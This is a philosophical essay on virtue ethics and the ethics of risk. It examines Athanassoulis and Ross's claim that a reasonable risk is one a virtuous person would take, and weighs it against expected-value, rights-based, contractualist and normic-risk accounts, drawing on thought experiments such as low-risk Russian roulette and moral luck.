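# Virtue ethics and acceptable risk: judging risks by the character of the risk-taker

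## What are risk, acceptable risk and virtue?

Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that give a person's character the central place. A virtue ethicist first considers what moves a person, what they notice and how they reason, and only then turns to consequences, duties or rights. The approach goes back to Aristotle. It became significant in modern moral philosophy after 1958, when the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked its two main rivals in her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" and urged a return to the ancient Greeks. Few philosophers have applied it to risk. Athanassoulis and Ross do so in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, where they hold that a reasonable risk is the sort of risk a virtuous person would take. Their claim competes with older and better-known tests of acceptable risk, and it relies on an Aristotelian idea of what a virtue is.

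### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Specialists use the word in several narrower senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) includes among them the unwanted event itself (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the cause of the event (smoking is a health risk) and the probability of the event (the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%). Professional risk analysts usually mean probability multiplied by severity, so the "risk" of an accident is the statistically expected number of deaths from it. That usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of reactor safety.

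All of these senses leave out the person who takes the risk. Athanassoulis and Ross therefore start from a distinction in Nicholas Rescher's *Risk* (1983) between risks we face and risks we take. Nobody controls how much rain falls, but people choose whether to build houses on a flood plain, and whoever builds there takes a risk for which they can be answerable. The morally difficult cases are mostly risk impositions, acts that expose other people to a chance of harm. If the builder sells the houses and moves to higher ground, the builder keeps the profit and the buyers become the harm-bearers, the people who will suffer if the risk turns out badly.

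Decision theorists also distinguish decisions by how much the risk-taker knows. A decision is "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities involve things like fair dice and coins. In other cases, people treat a probability as known to make the problem manageable. This does little harm with a machine part that has a long record of use. It is much less safe with an expert's estimate for a new type of part, and for an outsider, the possibility that the expert is wrong may be the larger part of the danger.

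Deep uncertainty lies at the far end of this scale, where no one can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes that matter. Precise figures can hide this uncertainty. If three safety valves each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail together seems to be one in a billion, but a single fire may destroy them all if they are in the same factory hall. Engineers have long allowed for what they cannot calculate. They commonly build a bridge to carry two or three times the greatest load they predict, and the margin also protects people against events nobody foresaw.

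Hansson uses an example to show that how much doubt we may set aside depends on what is at stake. A man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows that it is empty. Someone then points it at his head and asks if she may pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse and explain why in terms of probabilities, although he has learned nothing new about the gun. If Hansson is right, people make a value judgement before they calculate any risk, when they decide which possibilities to take seriously.

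### Actual and expected results

Suppose gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman able to stop it, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying. Or she can release the gas, which would keep the repairman safe but expose each of a hundred neighbours to a 0.01 probability of being killed. The example is adapted from Hansson, whose version has ten thousand neighbours, each with a 0.001 probability of being killed. The figures used here for the neighbours come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and make the choice close.

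One way to judge the manager's decision is by its actual result. If she sends the repairman in and he walks out alive, as he would one time in ten, she chose rightly because nobody died. Hansson calls this view actualism. He gives the case of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport, although there is a 50% risk that it will fall. The bridge holds. Most people would still think the engineer acted wrongly, but an actualist has to disagree. Actualism also has a practical problem, since the manager must choose before she knows the outcome. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* allows that actualism might still be used to judge past decisions, but some other theory would then have to guide the decision itself.

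The usual alternative is to judge the choice by its expected result, which depends on the possible outcomes and their probabilities at the time of choosing. On this view, the repairman's luck doesn't affect whether the manager chose well. Athanassoulis and Ross describe the literature on risk as mostly retrospective, justifying or criticising a decision according to whether the harm came about. That seems wrong about the main branch of the literature, because analysts who work with expected results judge a decision by what was known beforehand. Virtue ethicists do much the same, so the two must disagree about something other than luck.

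### Expected value, rights and contracts

To find the expected value of an option one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If each death counts as a loss of 1, sending in the repairman has an expected value of −0.9, and releasing the gas has an expected value of 100 × (−0.01), or −1. Anyone who maximises expected value must therefore send the repairman in.

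There is a good argument for this rule when similar decisions come up many times. If a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then a government that makes belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives over the years, because chance variations even out. They can't even out in a gas leak that happens once. If, for simplicity, the neighbours' fates are independent of one another, the chance that nobody dies is 0.1 if the repairman goes in and about 0.37 (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times) if the manager releases the gas. But releasing the gas also brings a chance of about 0.26 that two or more people die, which cannot happen if only the repairman is in danger. A sensible person might care about either of these facts, but neither can be seen from the average numbers of deaths, 0.9 and 1.

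The more serious difficulty is that the expected value is the same whoever bears the harm. A 0.9 probability of death for one man counts as less bad than a slightly larger total risk spread over many people. Hansson thinks that a rational decision-maker may refuse to minimise expected deaths in such a case, to avoid being unfair to a single individual. He finds the same fault in ordinary risk-benefit analysis. For example, a polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while the entire health risk falls on the people who live beside it. A defender of expected value can reply that unfairness is itself a bad outcome and should be given a number like any other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one could define outcomes widely enough to include infringed rights and even intentions, but not the moral significance of taking the risk, since that is not a property of any of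 the possible outcomes.

A theory of rights puts the individual first. The repairman has a right not to be killed by others, and it would be odd if this right gave him no protection against a 0.9 chance of being killed. But the neighbours have the same right, and a 0.01 chance is well above zero. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate the right. If every probability does, the manager may take neither option, and ordinary activities such as driving through a town are also forbidden.

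So there must be some limit on the probability of harm that people may impose on others. *Risk Ethics* holds that driving is unacceptable with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable at 1 in 1 billion. In the factory, a limit of 0.05 would protect the repairman but not the neighbours, while 0.005 would protect them all but leave the manager with no permissible option. The idea of a right gives no reason to prefer either figure, and Nozick saw that a tradition on which stealing a pin violates someone's rights cannot easily call small probabilities negligible.

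Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, answers on behalf of rights theorists by qualifying the right. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He then compares whether generally permitting or generally prohibiting a risk would be worse. Some risks would damage people's well-being too much if generally permitted, so whoever imposes them owes a sufficient reason, while prohibiting others would restrict people's freedom to act too much. This looks more promising than a numerical limit, although somebody still has to judge which reasons are sufficient for a leak like this one.

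T. M. Scanlon's contractualism asks whether an act can be justified to each person. An act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that objections to a principle must come from individuals speaking for themselves, and that many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one. In the factory case, the repairman can object to a 0.9 chance of death and no neighbour can object to more than 0.01, so the contractualist releases the gas. She would apparently do the same with Hansson's ten thousand neighbours, who each face a 0.001 chance of death, although she should then expect ten people to die.

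Much depends on whether the complaints are compared before or after the event. Afterwards, a neighbour killed by the gas has lost as much as the repairman would have. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob enjoys the benefits of cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. After his death, Bob has a strong objection to any principle that permits driving, but beforehand he would probably have accepted a very small chance of death in return for those benefits. Scanlon at first favoured comparing complaints after the event, but he and most other contractualists now prefer to compare them beforehand or to use some mixture of the two.

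Even when people judge a risk in advance, they may disagree about it, because they differ in the risks they have reason to accept. Jeb, an Amish farmer in another of the encyclopedia's examples, lives under a flight path and wants none of the benefits of air travel. He can object in advance to any chance of being killed by falling debris. A contractualist can reply that he perhaps benefits more generally from a society in which people may live as they choose. But people with less unusual ways of life also disagree about risk. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a growing number of decision theorists hold that rational people may be more or less averse to risk even when they value the outcomes identically. Two of the factory's neighbours could agree on how much their lives and the local jobs matter, yet one could accept a 0.01 chance of death for the sake of the jobs while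 the other refused it. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects on this basis that some people could reasonably reject the threshold for acceptable risk wherever the leading contractualist approaches set it.

Hansson doubts that asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions avoids the problem. John Rawls expected people who did not know their own place in society to protect whoever would be worst off, whereas the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise expected utility. If everyone did follow the same rule, the rule would already determine the answer, so their agreement would add nothing.

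### Aristotle on virtue

One could apply any of these tests to the factory without knowing anything about the manager except her options. Hansson thinks such an analysis leaves out that people take and impose risks, and that it matters who does so and with what intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick down on a person with throwing one from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between these acts is hard to express as a difference in probability. Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He does not conclude that character should decide such cases, but virtue ethicists address the same omission by starting from the agent.

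Athanassoulis and Ross quote Aristotle's definition of virtue from the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean". The mean is relative to us and fixed by reason, as a person of practical wisdom would fix it. A state of character is a settled disposition, so one good decision does not amount to a virtue. Virtue and vice lie in how a person is disposed to be moved by feelings such as fear or anger, and in which circumstances, not in the feelings themselves. Responding too much or too little to a feeling is a fault; courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness.

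This mean is relative to us, so it depends on the agent and the situation. It is not a fixed point on the scale of probabilities, somewhere between 0.01 and 0.9. The repairman who is trained for the work and knows what may happen may show an admirable disposition when he volunteers to enter the machine room. An apprentice who follows him in to be thought brave, and who can do nothing useful there, does not, even if both have the same chance of dying.

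Practical wisdom, in Greek *phronesis*, is the capacity to judge what matters in a particular situation and how much. In the manager's case it would include noticing that the neighbours do not know about the leak, that the repairman cannot freely refuse an order, or that the figure of 0.01 is somebody's guess. Aristotle offers no formula or threshold for this, and refers us instead to the judgement of the person who has practical wisdom.

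He also separates the virtuous person from the continent one, who does the right thing despite contrary feelings. Suppose that the manager ought to release the gas, and that two managers do so, each exposing the neighbours to the same 0.01 risk. The first gives the repairman's life and the neighbours' danger their proper weight and acts on that, with regret but without any desire to do otherwise. The second badly wants to send the repairman in, because dead neighbours would end her career, and she has to overcome that wish. Athanassoulis and Ross follow Aristotle in reserving full moral praise for someone who does the right thing knowingly, for the right reason, for its own sake and with the right emotion. To the objection that the second manager deserves more praise because she had the harder time, an Aristotelian can answer that her difficulty came from caring too much about her career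 while other people's lives were at stake, which is a defect even in someone who masters it.

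## What makes a risk reasonable to take, on the virtue account?

Calling a risk reasonable because a virtuous person would take it tells us little until we know what such a person would consider and why. Athanassoulis and Ross tried to explain this in 2010. They start with the situation in which someone has to decide about a risk, then identify who else the decision concerns, and only then turn to her reasons.

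### The circumstances of risk

On their definition, a person is in "the circumstances of risk" when five things are true:

1. She is considering some act.
2. She does not fully control how the act will turn out, and it could turn out in several ways.
3. She can estimate, at least roughly, how likely the various outcomes are.
4. Some of the outcomes are desirable and others undesirable, for her or for other people.
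5. The prospect of the good outcomes gives her enough reason to discount the bad ones, or to give them less weight.

Their example is a gambler considering a bet that she has a 1% chance of winning. She knows the odds and can't improve them. They think that her considering the bet at all shows that she believes the prospect of winning justifies it.

The last condition is the important one, but it also causes the most trouble. It depends on how things look to the decision-maker, so a foolish gambler meets it as easily as a prudent one. Structure magazine, which explained the account to structural engineers, also treats the condition as crucial and adds that a simple cost-benefit analysis cannot settle it. But people often consider a risk and find no good reason to take it. Read strictly, the definition implies that they were never in the circumstances of risk, although their refusal may show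 excellent judgement about risk. The condition also doesn't fit a driver who sets off on worn tyres without thinking about them. He doesn't discount the danger, because he hasn't noticed it, yet he is surely answerable for it. The definition seems to suit deliberate risk-taking better than negligence.

Requiring a rough estimate also excludes some cases that should count as risk-taking. As Hansson's doubts about known probabilities suggest, people under deep uncertainty may have no meaningful estimate. Under this requirement, someone who releases a new chemical into a river in complete ignorance of its effects would not be taking a risk. Most of the account could be kept without this condition, so a virtue ethicist would probably do well to drop it.

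A person takes a risk when she acts on her decision and starts a process that will end in one outcome or another, as when a gambler places her bet and the wheel spins. Merely being in the circumstances of risk is not enough. Once she has acted, she no longer controls the result, but she did control the choice. People ordinarily answer for what they freely choose, and Athanassoulis and Ross see no reason to make an exception for risks. A person who says that she could not have known how things would turn out may be telling the truth, but this does not excuse her, because she knew about that uncertainty when she chose to act.

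### Who decides, who may be harmed and who may gain

A risk involves people in three roles. The decision-maker chooses between the alternatives, the harm-bearer suffers if things go badly, and the potential beneficiary gains if they go well. One person may fill all three roles, as a solo climber more or less does. We tend to defer to her in that case because we assume that her reasons matter to her and that the risk is part of her plan of life. In the gas leak case, different people fill the roles. The manager decides, and either option endangers one party for the benefit of the other.

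Athanassoulis and Ross follow Rescher in regarding a risk as most problematic when the decision-maker stands to gain and someone else stands to be harmed. They also note that some of the people who could be harmed are much easier to overlook than others. A surgeon can see the patient, but a company that knowingly sells a faulty product may know that 1% of its customers will encounter the fault without knowing which ones. People who dump effluent in a river may be endangering people not yet born. Other risks, such as smoking beside a colleague, are negligible on each occasion and become serious only when repeated.

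Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, borrows a case from David McCarthy that shows why risks to unidentified people matter. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he secretly dumps it in a pond he shares with a neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he dumps it in the river, each of a million people downstream has only a one-in-a-million chance, but if those chances are independent, the probability that somebody will be harmed is nearly two in three. On the virtue account, a man who preferred the river because he could picture no particular victim would have failed to see his situation clearly.

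Athanassoulis and Ross go further and say that what matters morally is that a decision-maker considers exposing people to harm and then chooses to, not the exposure itself. This is hard to accept as it stands. Her choice matters because of what it may do to other people, and a virtuous decision-maker would presumably be thinking about them, not about how well she is choosing.

### Judging the decision when it is made

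If an agent controls her choice but not its result, it seems fair to judge the choice by the grounds she had at the time. A parent who bets the food money on a horse shows the same fault whether or not the horse wins. The English philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case, in which a fictionalised Gauguin abandons his family and goes to Tahiti, hoping to become a great painter. Williams held that only success could justify Gauguin's choice, which would make the justification depend partly on luck.

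Athanassoulis, in *Common-Sense Virtue Ethics and Moral Luck*, replies with two variations on the story. In one, Gauguin has already shown great promise and has only a 5% chance of failing, but he fails. In the other, he has only a 5% chance of succeeding, but he succeeds. She finds the first decision justified and the second unjustified, and Gauguin could have known this before he sailed.

Athanassoulis says that the probabilities only help to show what kind of act the risk-taker performed, and don't by themselves decide whether the risk was reasonable. A man who stakes other people's welfare on a slim chance is callous if they have not consented, he has obligations to them and he alone will gain, and we blame him for that callousness. But then her verdict on the promising Gauguin, who has a 95% chance of producing masterpieces, looks too generous. His good odds may show that he isn't a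 fool, but they hardly clear him of callousness, since he also leaves a wife and children who have not consented and who gain nothing from those odds.

### Two tests of a person's reasons

Athanassoulis and Ross say that anyone evaluating a decision to take a risk should check whether the agent's reasons show a clear and accurate view of the situation and a proportionate, rational response to it.

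People select and describe what they perceive, so correct facts alone don't give them an accurate view. Suppose a thief takes a handbag that a woman has put by her feet in a café. She can say "I lost my handbag" or "my handbag was stolen". Both are true, but the first draws attention to her carelessness and the second to the wrong someone did her. Likewise, a ferry captain might describe the same voyage by saying that the weather was unpredictable or that he sailed despite a gale warning. Situational appreciation is the ability to see which features of a particular case matter morally. Athanassoulis and Ross doubt that any general rule could replace it, since what matters changes from case to case.

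A person may also see the danger clearly and remain unmoved. An Aristotelian therefore requires a proportionate response, which includes feeling as well as calculation. An engineer writing in Structure magazine asks his fellow engineers whether they could really hold public safety paramount, as their professional codes require, and care about the people who will use their buildings, while having no feelings towards those people.

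As worded, this second requirement could excuse a cruel person. The response must be proportionate within the agent's "subjective motivational set", Williams's phrase for, roughly, the desires, attachments and projects that a person already has, and a cruel act could be perfectly proportionate to a cruel person's desires. Athanassoulis and Ross plainly do not want to excuse her, since they also compare an agent's reasons with those of an ideally virtuous person, and this comparison must be the one that counts. The test's usefulness then depends on how well we can tell what a virtuous person would find proportionate. They are fairly confident that we can, because people call one another cruel, callous or kind without much trouble, by a loose comparison with models they have picked up during their education. That is plausible for a flagrant case like the one they discuss next, but less so where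 decent people disagree, as two of the factory's neighbours might about the risk from the gas.

### The lorry driver and the Russian roulette player

Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) restates the case with a driver who is sober, attentive and going at a safe speed when the child suddenly darts out. Athanassoulis and Ross compare him with Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a person who plays Russian roulette on an unsuspecting victim. Both the driver and the player knowingly expose someone else to a risk of death, so the gravity of the possible harm cannot explain why we blame only the player.

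Athanassoulis and Ross explain the difference by the complicity of the people at risk, the quality of the agent's reasons, and the distribution of burdens and benefits. The roulette player's victim doesn't know about the danger and did nothing to get into it. People who use roads know that anyone who runs in front of a lorry may be killed, and a small child shares this knowledge at least through a parent, which is why the law expects parents to supervise children near traffic. The player's only reason is her own gratification, whereas driving brings food to the shops and lets people live far from work. The player also gets all the enjoyment and faces none of the danger, while everyone on the road shares the benefits and the risks, including drivers, whose own children could run out into traffic.

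The player is vicious because her desire for excitement moves her even when satisfying it requires risking another person's life. The desire is not itself a vice, since it also leads other people to climb mountains. Her fault may lie in how she sees the situation, if she fails to recognize her victim's worth, or in how she responds to it, if she recognizes that worth and goes ahead anyway.

Athanassoulis and Ross overstate parts of their case for the driver. A three-year-old is not complicit in the traffic system in any meaningful sense. Road users also do not share its dangers equally, because a lorry driver in a high steel cab is better protected than a cyclist, and people who cannot afford a car may get more of the danger than of the benefit. The comparison may still hold, but these differences suggest that the case for driving is stronger on some roads than on others, and that a driver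 of good character would notice which kind of road he was on.

### Holding probability fixed

The two cases also differ greatly in how likely someone is to die. With one bullet in six chambers, the roulette player has a one-in-six chance of killing her victim, while the chance that a careful driver will kill someone on a given journey is minute. Perhaps we blame the player only because her risk is so much higher, and the other differences between the cases don't matter.

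To find out, we can make the probabilities equal. Smith describes a "low-risk" version of the game in which only one of many revolvers is loaded, with a single bullet. The player picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. With about 167,000 six-chambered revolvers, the chance of killing him is one in a million. Suppose she does this for fun, and that the driver's journey also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody.

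Few people would say that she now behaves as well as the driver. Smith holds that no amount of pleasure could justify the game and that a bystander could still use force to stop it. He accepts that adding revolvers may make the game less bad, so probability matters to some degree. But probability cannot explain a moral difference between two acts that are equally likely to kill, and to that extent Athanassoulis and Ross are right.

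It doesn't follow that their own explanation is correct. Smith also compares the game with making toast. Using a toaster carries a chance, on the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and with enough revolvers the game would be even less likely to kill someone. Suppose a man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He doesn't want to endanger anyone; he just wants toast, as he does every other morning, and the probability of a death is no higher than usual. If he accepts, he is hardly better than someone who plays for the sake of the danger. The benefit he seeks therefore cannot explain the difference between playing the game and making toast.

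A virtue ethicist needs to explain why firing a revolver at a man's head for a piece of toast is much worse than switching on a toaster, when the revolver is no more likely to kill. They will want to say that a reason can be judged good or bad only against what a person is prepared to do for it, and that firing the revolver for toast shows contempt for the man's life. It does, but this answer assumes that firing the revolver is much worse, which is what they needed to explain.

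The distribution of benefits and burdens looks more promising, because the neighbour presumably makes toast too. Smith is not persuaded by Nozick's related suggestion that everyday risks differ from the game because they have value for society or are a normal and important part of people's lives. Making toast would be no worse if hardly anybody owned a toaster, and something like roulette would be little better if it were an established custom that people considered important, as in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery". I doubt that an equal chance of being the next target would have reconciled many of Jackson's villagers to the custom.

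Smith's own solution is to distinguish the probability of a harm from its "normic" risk, which depends on how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. The less explanation a harm would need, the higher its normic risk. If toast leads to a death, we look for a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or nobody waking up to raise the alarm. If the game leads to a death, no such explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in the one that came up. The victim's death is one of the normal outcomes of the game however many revolvers there are, and Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risk.

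The lorry driver also does well by this standard, although Smith does not discuss him. If a sober driver in a sound vehicle kills a child, we have to explain the death by something besides his driving, such as a gate that someone left open. If he was drunk, much less needs explaining. This helps to repair the virtue account, because deaths on the road are abnormal largely because people take care to prevent them, by servicing their brakes, slowing down near schools and watching the pavement. Athanassoulis and Ross mention such precautions, and hold that a driver who has done all that is required to manage the risk is not responsible for the risk that remains. But they leave precaution out of their list of factors, where it seems to belong. The woman with 167,000 revolvers has made a death very improbable, but she has done nothing to prevent it if she has picked the loaded one.

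Smith judges risks without examining anyone's character, and one of his cases poses a problem for people who do. A man who isn't hungry switches on his toaster solely to impose some small risk of death on his neighbour. His motive is malicious, but Smith finds it plausible that the act is still permissible, and he thinks the neighbour would go too far even by smashing the toaster. Athanassoulis and Ross could accept all this and still call the decision vicious, because they first judge whether risk-taking is virtuous or vicious and then derive whether it is right or wrong. They would then have to explain why a vicious decision is not wrong in this case.

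### Some cautious generalisations

Athanassoulis and Ross think it is impossible to give a formula for the ethics of risk. They offer some generalisations to guide judgement, but these do not replace looking at each case.

The virtue account starts from the respect due to people who may be harmed. Possible harm to anyone other than the risk-taker is a significant reason against the risk, though other considerations can outweigh it, and it is weaker if those people are complicit or would probably consent. A decision-maker must also compare the possible harm with the possible benefit, and should be more reluctant to risk severe, lasting and widespread harm, even at a very low probability, than minor, brief harm to a few people. Severity, duration and scope may, however, support different judgments about which risk is worse.

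Most people think a risk-taker is more to blame if the harm was more likely. Athanassoulis and Ross explain this by what the risk-taker could reasonably expect. If harm was probable, she acted expecting it, whereas if it was improbable, she could reasonably hope it would not happen.

They treat nuclear power as an exception. A serious malfunction at a nuclear power station is relatively unlikely, so its builders can reasonably expect that one will not happen. But they argue that the consequences would be so grave that this expectation becomes a minor consideration. In their view, people should never, or almost never, risk some outcomes. They link this to the precautionary principle, the idea that a sufficiently serious threat can call for precautions before anyone has shown that the harm will occur.

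Athanassoulis and Ross also hold that a risk is harder to defend when there are safer ways to the same end, which complicates the example of nuclear power. Fossil fuels used to look like the safe alternative, but given global warming they no longer do, so the decision-maker faces serious harms either way. A rule against ever risking catastrophe doesn't help someone who risks one whatever she does. Perhaps that is why they write "almost never", but they do not say what would make an exception legitimate. A person who maximises expected value at least has a procedure, and she doesn't have to change explanations when the harm becomes large enough. But she needs figures for both dangers, and a small error in a tiny probability could reverse her answer.

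### Is the contrast with consequentialism overdrawn?

Athanassoulis and Ross fairly object that actualism judges risks by hindsight, but the objection doesn't apply to expected-value theorists. Like Athanassoulis and Ross, they judge risks in advance, so they would condemn the ordinary Russian roulette player whether or not her gun went off.

Virtue ethicists and expected-value theorists are not the only ones who judge risks by the evidence available to the agent. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek does too, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. On his view, people have a duty to take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before they act, but they cannot be morally required to know what was beyond them. He criticises Thomson for relying on the facts as they turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) reports that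 David Enoch makes the same point about rationality, using the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose well depends on the probabilities she had to go on, so a miss does not show that she chose badly.

Athanassoulis and Ross object that the standard approach makes the roulette player's choice seem rational, because the game is likely to give her the excitement she wants. That follows only if her desires alone count. A consequentialist also counts the victim's life, and a one-in-six chance of losing it will outweigh any thrill.

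With the low-risk game their complaint is much stronger. Say that the thrill is worth 2 units and the victim's death would be a loss of 1,000,000. If the chance of killing him is one in a million, the expected value of playing is

2 − (0.000001 × 1,000,000) = 1

which is more than the value of leaving him alone. Smith draws attention to this consequence: given enough revolvers, the game could have a higher expected utility than making toast. The consequentialist can't escape by making the loss of a life infinite, since she would then have to forbid driving. She could refuse to count pleasure that a person takes in endangering others, or she could add a large penalty for unfairness. But she would need a reason for choosing those adjustments, and the obvious reason is that the player's attitude to her victim is contemptible.

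Athanassoulis and Ross concede that sophisticated consequentialists may be able to adopt their insights, and do not claim them for virtue ethics alone. They do claim, however, that one cannot explain why an act is right without appealing to virtue. The low-risk game gives this some support, but it hardly settles the matter, since Smith would explain the same verdict by appealing to a right. According to Structure magazine, the two philosophers add in a 2012 chapter that relying on a calculation of utility can distribute the burdens of risk unfairly. This is a better objection than the one about hindsight, but it is not unique to virtue ethics either.

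### Moral luck

A different objection to judging decisions in advance is that we blame people more when harm results. Suppose two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in his path. Most of us would blame that driver much more, although neither man had any control over where the child was. Similarly, courts in the United States punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the intended victim survived only because he tripped.

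Williams and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s as "moral luck". It arises because we also accept that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Control Principle. If it is true, the two drivers deserve the same blame.

Athanassoulis accepts that equally reckless people deserve equal blame whatever harm results, and recommends that we give up the contrary intuition. She attributes that intuition partly to the law, which defines many offences by the harm it seeks to prevent and cannot convict a drunk driver of manslaughter when nobody has died. Morally, the drunk who gets home safely is as reckless as the one who kills. Someone who takes his eyes off the road for a moment deserves only a little blame even if a death follows, since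 all drivers are inattentive now and then. To be consistent, we must either condemn the drunk who gets home as severely as we now condemn the one who kills, or treat both as leniently as we now treat the one who gets home.

Michael Zimmerman, another critic of moral luck, makes the conclusion easier to accept by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver whose brakes failed in front of a child is responsible for more than the other man, because he is responsible for a death, but he is not more blameworthy.

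Some experimental evidence supports Athanassoulis. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked people to compare two agents whose cases differed only in the outcome, and most judged them equally blameworthy. When each participant read about only one agent, those who read about the more harmful outcome assigned more blame, but nearly all of the difference could be explained by their judging that agent more negligent. So people seem to treat the harm as evidence about the person who caused it, which fits the virtue account rather well. This tendency could also mislead people who apply the account, since an investigator who already knows about an accident may see carelessness in a decision she would have called sensible before it happened. The experiments also don't show whether people's judgments of blame are correct.

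Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, thinks we are right to blame people more when harm results. We feel more guilt when we have caused harm and more resentment towards people who have, and he thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. In his view, we object to blame for freakish events, and a gunman who hits his target isn't lucky merely because no hurricane blew the bullet aside. Smith's view is similar, since he would count a death in the low-risk game as one of its normal outcomes. If the gun goes off, the player cannot plead bad luck. Athanassoulis would answer that a player who hears only a click is just as callous. Moore could grant that and still insist that the player who has killed a man is to blame for more. That would leave open whether she is only to blame for more, as Zimmerman would say, or also deserves more blame.

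The faultless lorry driver is a separate case, because hardly anyone blames him. Williams used him to introduce agent-regret, the distress people feel at harm they caused, even blamelessly. The driver's distress differs from a passer-by's because he thinks that he did this, and he may want to make amends. Athanassoulis regards his regret as evidence of sensitivity, not guilt. Susan Wolf goes a little further and describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of what one does, beyond what justice requires, much as generous people give more than they owe.

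Virtue ethicists should welcome Wolf's suggestion, but it does not fit easily with the claim that moral judgment should focus on the moment of decision. Two drivers may take equal care with their brakes and speed, and one may then shrug off the death of a child. We would think worse of him, and we would have learned something about his character that his decision to drive did not show.

Athanassoulis acknowledges that luck also affects what sort of person somebody becomes. Michael Slote argued that a virtue ethicist avoids the problem of luck by judging motives, but she objects that this removes only luck in results. Temperament, upbringing, teachers and company all help to form people's characters, and are largely outside their control. The English murderer Myra Hindley claimed that she would have led a normal life if she had not met and fallen in love with Ian Brady, a claim Athanassoulis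 finds disquieting. But her own account faces the same difficulty, because the roulette player's callousness may also come from a childhood that she did not choose.

Aristotle seems to have accepted that good character depends on a fortunate upbringing. Williams might have preferred that view to Athanassoulis's attempt to keep luck out of our judgements of risk-takers. In *Virtue Ethics and the Morality System*, Queloz and van Ackeren describe the kind of moral theory Williams attacked as one whose central aim is to shelter life from luck, and they ask how far virtue ethicists escape his criticism. A philosopher who says that no accident after the decision can change her verdict on the risk-taker appears to share some of that aim. If she accepts that luck helps form character, she needs a reason to exclude luck in the results. Her best reason is probably that a reckless choice expresses the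 risk-taker's character, however it was formed, while the position of the bullet does not.

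## Does the risk-taker's character decide whether the risk is permissible?

A man who switches on his toaster only to endanger his neighbour has a vicious reason for doing something that anyone may do. We can judge separately whether he may switch it on, whether he deserves blame, and what the act shows about his character. Someone might well answer that he may switch it on, that he deserves blame, and that he is malicious, or at least acted maliciously on this occasion.

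### The gambling parent and the roulette player

Athanassoulis and Ross separate the act from the person in an example about a parent who can either bet half her salary on the horses or spend it on food and utility bills for her children. A virtuous person would spend it on the children, because it is unreasonable to stake their food and heating on a small chance of winning. The parent can do the same even if she is not virtuous. How she comes to choose this "need not feature in the basic moral evaluation of her action", though it does matter when evaluating her character. She therefore still acts rightly if she spends the money on her children only to impress a social worker.

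They treat Russian roulette differently. They write that playing it is morally unacceptable because the player's motive, a desire for the excitement of almost killing someone, is unacceptable. But if the parent's motive doesn't matter in evaluating her act, it is hard to see why the player's motive should settle how we evaluate hers.

We can test their claim about roulette by changing the motive. Suppose a woman plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man because she sincerely believes, on no evidence, that the click of an empty chamber will cure his heart disease. Her good motive doesn't make the game any more acceptable, so it can be wrong without a cruel one. Athanassoulis and Ross also say that the player's cruelty makes us sure that the risk is unacceptable, which is easier to defend. Hardly anyone could have a good reason to play, so cruelty is a reliable sign of a bad risk even if it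 isn't what makes the risk bad.

When Athanassoulis and Ross call risk-taking "only derivatively" right or wrong, they could mean that the rightness of a risk depends on the motives of the person who takes it, or that it depends on what a virtuous person would do, regardless of who takes it. The parent's case fits the second reading. The toaster case does too, since a virtuous person might make toast. On that reading, they can call the man's decision vicious without calling his act wrong.

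### What one choice shows

Athanassoulis and Ross conclude from a single game that the roulette player, whatever happens when she pulls the trigger, is a person who takes unacceptable risks with other people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) warns that it is reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially if we don't know her reasons. An honest person does more than tell the truth; she also prefers honest friends and isn't amused by certain stories about swindlers, and one act can't show all of that. But a single act of great cruelty may be stronger evidence of character than a single kindness, since people have many ordinary reasons to be kind once and hardly any to play roulette with a stranger's life.

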